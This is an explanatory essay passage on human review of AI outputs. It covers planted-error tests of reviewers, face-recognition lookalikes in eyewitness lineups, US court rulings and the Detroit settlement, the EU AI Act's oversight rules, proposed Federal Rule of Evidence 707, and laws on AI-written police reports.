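The arithmetic works only if the seeded errors are as hard to catch as the AI's real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most mistyped digits but fewer than a third of the errors that required understanding the emissions rules. An organisation that planted only mistyped digits would therefore think its reviewers much better than they are. Reusing the AI's past mistakes makes the test more realistic, but it leaves out the mistakes that nobody discovered.

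People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Growns and Kukucka (2021) found that the proportion of matching prints also affects mistakes in fingerprint comparison.

If an AI makes one mistake in 1,000 outputs and the organisation plants ten more, reviewers see 11 times as many errors, which may keep them more alert. But the miss rate measured with planted errors applies only while the planting continues, and a short test packed with errors will make reviewers look better than they are on an ordinary day. Any extra alertness may also fade quickly, as it seemed to among the programmers in a small study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

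Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors, which might have unusual file names, lack the normal case history or always arrive early in the shift. Reviewers who notice this can catch every planted error and still miss real ones. An organisation could test for this by mixing old planted errors with real errors that were discovered later, and asking experienced reviewers to separate them. If the reviewers do better than chance, the planted errors are too easy to tell apart from real ones.

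A planted error must never take effect, even if the reviewer approves it. The software has to stop a planted command before it runs, and remove a planted diagnosis before another doctor can read it. If the planted error replaced a real output, somebody still has to review the original. Face searches need particular care because a planted face usually belongs to a real person. If a reviewer mistakenly accepted it as a match and it stayed in the case file, the police could arrest someone the organisation already knew was innocent.

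## What do courts and laws now require?

US courts have ruled on suggestive lineups for decades and are now starting to deal with face searches and AI-written reports. Lawmakers have begun to require human review of some AI outputs. Most of these rules limit what an organisation may do with a face match or an AI-written draft, but few control what the reviewer sees first.

### The Supreme Court's test for suggestive identifications

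In 1970 an undercover officer in Hartford, Connecticut, bought heroin from a man in a doorway. The officer described the seller to a colleague, who thought he knew the man and left a single photograph on the officer's desk. Two days after the sale, the officer looked at the photograph and identified the man in it as the seller.

In *Manson v. Brathwaite* (1977), the US Supreme Court allowed this identification as evidence. Under its test, a judge first decides whether the police used an unnecessarily suggestive procedure. If they did, the judge decides whether the identification is reliable anyway by weighing five factors against the corrupting effect of the suggestion: how good a view the witness had, how closely they paid attention, how accurate their earlier description was, how certain they were when they made the identification, and how much time had passed since the crime. The Court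 chose this test over automatic exclusion, which would sometimes keep reliable evidence from a jury.

Suggestion can help an identification pass the test meant to guard against it. Judges learn about the witness's view, attention and certainty mostly from the witness, and confirming feedback leads witnesses to overstate all three. Suppose two witnesses had the same poor view of a thief. One hears nothing after picking a suspect and says, "I only caught a glimpse, but I think it's him." The police tell the other that she picked the right man, and she later testifies that she saw him well and has no doubt. Her identification looks better on three of the five factors, even though the police handled it worse.

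The Court did refer to certainty at the time of the identification, and if somebody immediately wrote down how sure the witness was, later feedback can't change that record. Without a record, the judge has only the witness's memory of how sure they were. Even a witness who states their confidence immediately may be too confident if the officer gave a hint before they chose.

The test is also poorly suited to face searches because none of its five factors concerns how the police found the suspect. A defence lawyer can argue that a lineup was suggestive because the software had picked a lookalike, but must persuade the judge that this counts as suggestion even if the officer ran the lineup perfectly. In *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), the Court limited the test to suggestive circumstances that the police arranged, so it does not cover a witness who finds a lookalike on social media without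 police involvement.

### New Jersey's response

In *State v. Henderson* (2011), New Jersey's Supreme Court reviewed the eyewitness research and concluded that the *Manson* test did not adequately measure reliability or deter police misconduct. Investigators in that case had pressed an unsure witness to choose from a set of photographs.

Under the new procedure, a defendant with some evidence of suggestion can get a pretrial hearing, where prosecutors must offer proof that the identification is reliable. The judge considers whether the lineup was blind, what instructions the witness heard, how well the fillers matched, whether anyone gave the witness feedback, and whether the police recorded the witness's confidence before any feedback. The judge also considers conditions such as distance, lighting and stress. If the jury hears the identification, the judge explains the relevant risks.

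This corrects the worst flaw in *Manson*, because feedback now counts against a witness's certainty. But to have an identification excluded, a defendant must still prove a very substantial likelihood that it was mistaken, so juries will hear many doubtful ones. New Jersey's jury instructions may not help them much. When Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson tested the instructions on mock jurors in 2015, the jurors became less willing to convict whether the identification was strong or weak. In the terms used for witnesses, the instructions raised the jurors' criterion without improving their discriminability.

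New Jersey courts have also dealt with face searches that prosecutors didn't disclose in enough detail for the defence to challenge. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), an appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the search that had led police to the defendant. A lawyer can use this information to explain to a jury why the witness may have picked a lookalike, but it comes too late to prevent a mistaken pick.

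### The Detroit settlement

The 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit directly addresses the lookalike problem. The table lists its main terms, taken from the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement*. For each term, it also gives the cause of error that the term blocks and what the term does not address.

| Term | Error it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
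| No lineup without independent, reliable evidence against the suspect | A witness picks a lookalike whom only the software has linked to the crime | Detectives may disagree about what counts as independent |
| No arrest warrant based only on a match and a lineup | Police count one resemblance twice | The extra evidence may be weak |
| The lineup must use a different photograph from the one the search returned | The witness sees the very picture that the software found most similar | The same person may look just as similar in another picture |
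| Nobody may tell the witness about the match | The witness defers to the computer | An officer who knows the suspect may still give a hint |
| The witness must report their confidence | The court never learns of early doubts | Feedback may come before the report |
| The witness sees one photograph at a time | The witness compares the faces and picks the closest | A lookalike may still seem familiar enough |
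| Prosecutors receive the search records if anyone is charged | The defence never learns of the search | Disclosure comes after the arrest |

The requirement for independent evidence is the most valuable of these. In the earlier invented example, a lookalike with a 1 in 10 chance of being guilty was still only 21% likely to be guilty after a witness picked him. If phone records with a likelihood ratio of 40 had also placed him near the scene, they would have raised his probability of guilt from 10% to about 82% before the lineup, and the witness's choice would then have raised it to about 91%.

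The ACLU calls sequential lineups, which show photographs one at a time, a best practice, although the laboratory evidence slightly favours showing them together. The ACLU's summary does not mention double-blind lineups, so the officer running the lineup may know who the suspect is. In that case, showing the photographs one at a time may still limit the officer's hints.

Analysts must also record the quality of the probe image and how many other photographs of the suspect were in the database but did not come up as a lead. The count is useful because if the database holds five photographs of a man and the search returns only one, the resemblance may come from the lighting or angle of that picture. But the summary lists no rule about whether analysts compare the faces before they see the scores and ranking, so the software can still influence their choice.

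Before seeking a warrant, the detective must document the independent evidence and get two supervisors to approve it. The supervisors will know about the match, so their approval doesn't independently support it, but they can still notice if the file contains no other evidence.

There is little public evidence of how well Detroit has complied with the settlement. All three of the city's known wrongful arrests happened before it, which is mildly encouraging, but some cases elsewhere took years to become public. The audit of past warrants could reveal more. If the only evidence in a case was a match, or a match and a lineup, the police must inform the prosecutor, who may then inform the defence. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, according to the ACLU of Michigan's announcement of the terms.

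### What counts as corroboration?

In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled in Alain Vizcay Osorio's Kentucky lawsuit that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech. He refused to dismiss the case and found that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, did not have qualified immunity at this stage. Qualified immunity protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right.

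Kilmer denies doing anything wrong, and the ruling does not establish that he did. When deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit, a judge assumes its factual claims are true, and Osorio claims that Kilmer relied on the match alone. Other federal trial judges don't have to follow the decision.

Meredith also saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he came to suspect Osorio. A similar issue arose in *State v. Tolbert*, which followed a homicide in Cleveland. The ACLU of Ohio argued that police had improperly hidden their reliance on a face search when they applied for a search warrant.

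The Kentucky ruling leaves open what would corroborate a match. That question matters in cases like Porcha Woodruff's, where the carjacking victim had picked her from a lineup. The ACLU argued that the flawed search had tainted the investigation and that police therefore lacked probable cause (*Woodruff v. Oliver*, 2024). Woodruff lost in August 2025. The judge noted that the officer was not immediately aware of evidence ruling out Woodruff as an accomplice, according to Michigan Public. Woodruff's lawyer said that investigators should have looked further and that he planned to appeal.

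The two decisions are compatible. The federal appeals court that covers both Michigan and Kentucky has held that officers may usually rely on an eyewitness for probable cause, unless they have an apparent reason to think the witness is lying or mistaken. The lookalike problem is a good reason to suspect a mistake, but it may not be apparent to an officer who has never heard of it. Until courts treat the problem as a reason to doubt the witness, adding a lineup to a face match may increase an officer's legal protection much more than it strengthens the evidence.

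The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group is a body of practitioners that writes guidance on comparing faces. Its draft guidance on investigative leads advises against using an eyewitness as the only corroboration of a lead. This would prevent the kind of double counting that occurred in Woodruff's case if police followed it, but the group cannot require them to.

Written policies have failed to prevent some arrests based on a face recognition match. Osorio's complaint says that the Florence police already treated face recognition only as a source of leads, and Jacksonville Beach had a similar rule before Robert Dillon's arrest. We can't tell from these cases how often officers break such rules, because nobody sues over an arrest that a policy prevented. A law might be more effective, and a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest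 warrants.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has broader rules on human review. Article 14 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, hiring and credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, ignore or override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

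Vicente and Matute's experiments showed that awareness is a weak safeguard. The power to override an output helps only if the reviewer realises that the output is wrong.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching for an unknown person's face in a database. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks that people are who they claim to be. EU or national law can also exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the requirement as disproportionate.

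Two checks can catch a careless mistake by one reviewer, but "separately" does not require either person to judge the faces before seeing the system's answer. According to the Act's preamble, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record their separate checks automatically. In the laptop example, two reviewers' agreement had a likelihood ratio of 100 if they worked blind but at most 4 if both had seen the score, and they could satisfy Article 14 either way.

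A separate provision, Article 26, forbids police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a face search in recorded footage. As in the Kentucky ruling, the word "solely" means that a reviewer's or witness's agreement could satisfy the rule even if it adds little evidence.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet, so there is no compliance record to assess. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments now in force postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay gives time for the necessary standards and support measures. Those standards could still specify what a reviewer should see first.

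### A proposed US rule on machine-generated evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert witness's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A machine's output can avoid this test if nobody testifies as an expert about it.

The draft of proposed Rule 707 quoted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* covers machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet them. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments.

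Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 will not take effect soon. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal, so any version is more than three years away, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026.

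The American Bar Association opposes the rule because it thinks the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Other critics fear that the rule would encourage lawyers to present AI evidence without a human expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. If Roth is right, the rule would add a test for AI evidence presented without an expert, which may now face none.

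Rule 707 would keep some unreliable outputs from a jury, but it would do little about contamination. In the laptop case, prosecutors could leave out the score and call the reviewer who clicked "confirmed". If the reviewer testified as an expert, Rule 707 would not apply, even if the reviewer's answer had been based entirely on the score. The rule also would not cover a match used only as a lead, because the jury would hear the eyewitness's testimony and not see the software's output. The Federal Rules of Evidence also do not govern applications for arrest warrants, where the errors in the Williams and Woodruff cases caused harm.

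Defendants already have one way to find out what a reviewer saw. According to the committee's summary, the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that prosecutors can't introduce a testimonial forensic report through an expert who had no part in making it. A face examiner who writes such a report will therefore normally have to testify if prosecutors want to use it. A defence lawyer can then ask whether the score was on the screen, but an examiner who recorded no judgment before seeing the score may be unable to say what difference it made.

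### Disclosure of AI-written police reports

Utah and California passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025. Under both laws, police must disclose in the report that they used AI, and an officer must confirm that they have reviewed the report for accuracy. California also requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings it drew on.

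The EFF found that nobody could tell which parts of a Draft One report the AI had written. Keeping the draft solves this problem, and a defence lawyer in California can compare it with the final report. If they are identical, the officer may have approved the draft without much thought, or it may have needed no changes. But neither state requires officers to record their memories before they read the draft, so the lawyer can't tell from the comparison whether a detail came from the officer's memory or from the software.

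A recent Arizona case shows how little a court may learn from a disclosure. The news article *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes the arrest of Anthony Quidera in October 2026 on charges that included drunk driving. The trooper reported that Quidera had driven at over 100 mph and smelled of alcohol. The statement ended with a notice that the trooper had used the tool Truleo AI and that all the facts came from the trooper's own account.

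The court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, wrote that he could not meaningfully weigh whether AI had written all or part of the factual allegations. He found that the court could not determine probable cause and released Quidera, who then missed his trial date.

If the notice was accurate, the trooper supplied the facts and the software only put them into words, which is less likely to contaminate memory than a draft based on body-camera audio. Fenzel had no way to check this. Notes written by the trooper before the software produced anything would have given Fenzel something to compare with the report. Without such notes, the police may lose a case because they disclosed their use of the software, even when the officer's memory is sound, and officers in places that don't require disclosure will have a reason to omit it.
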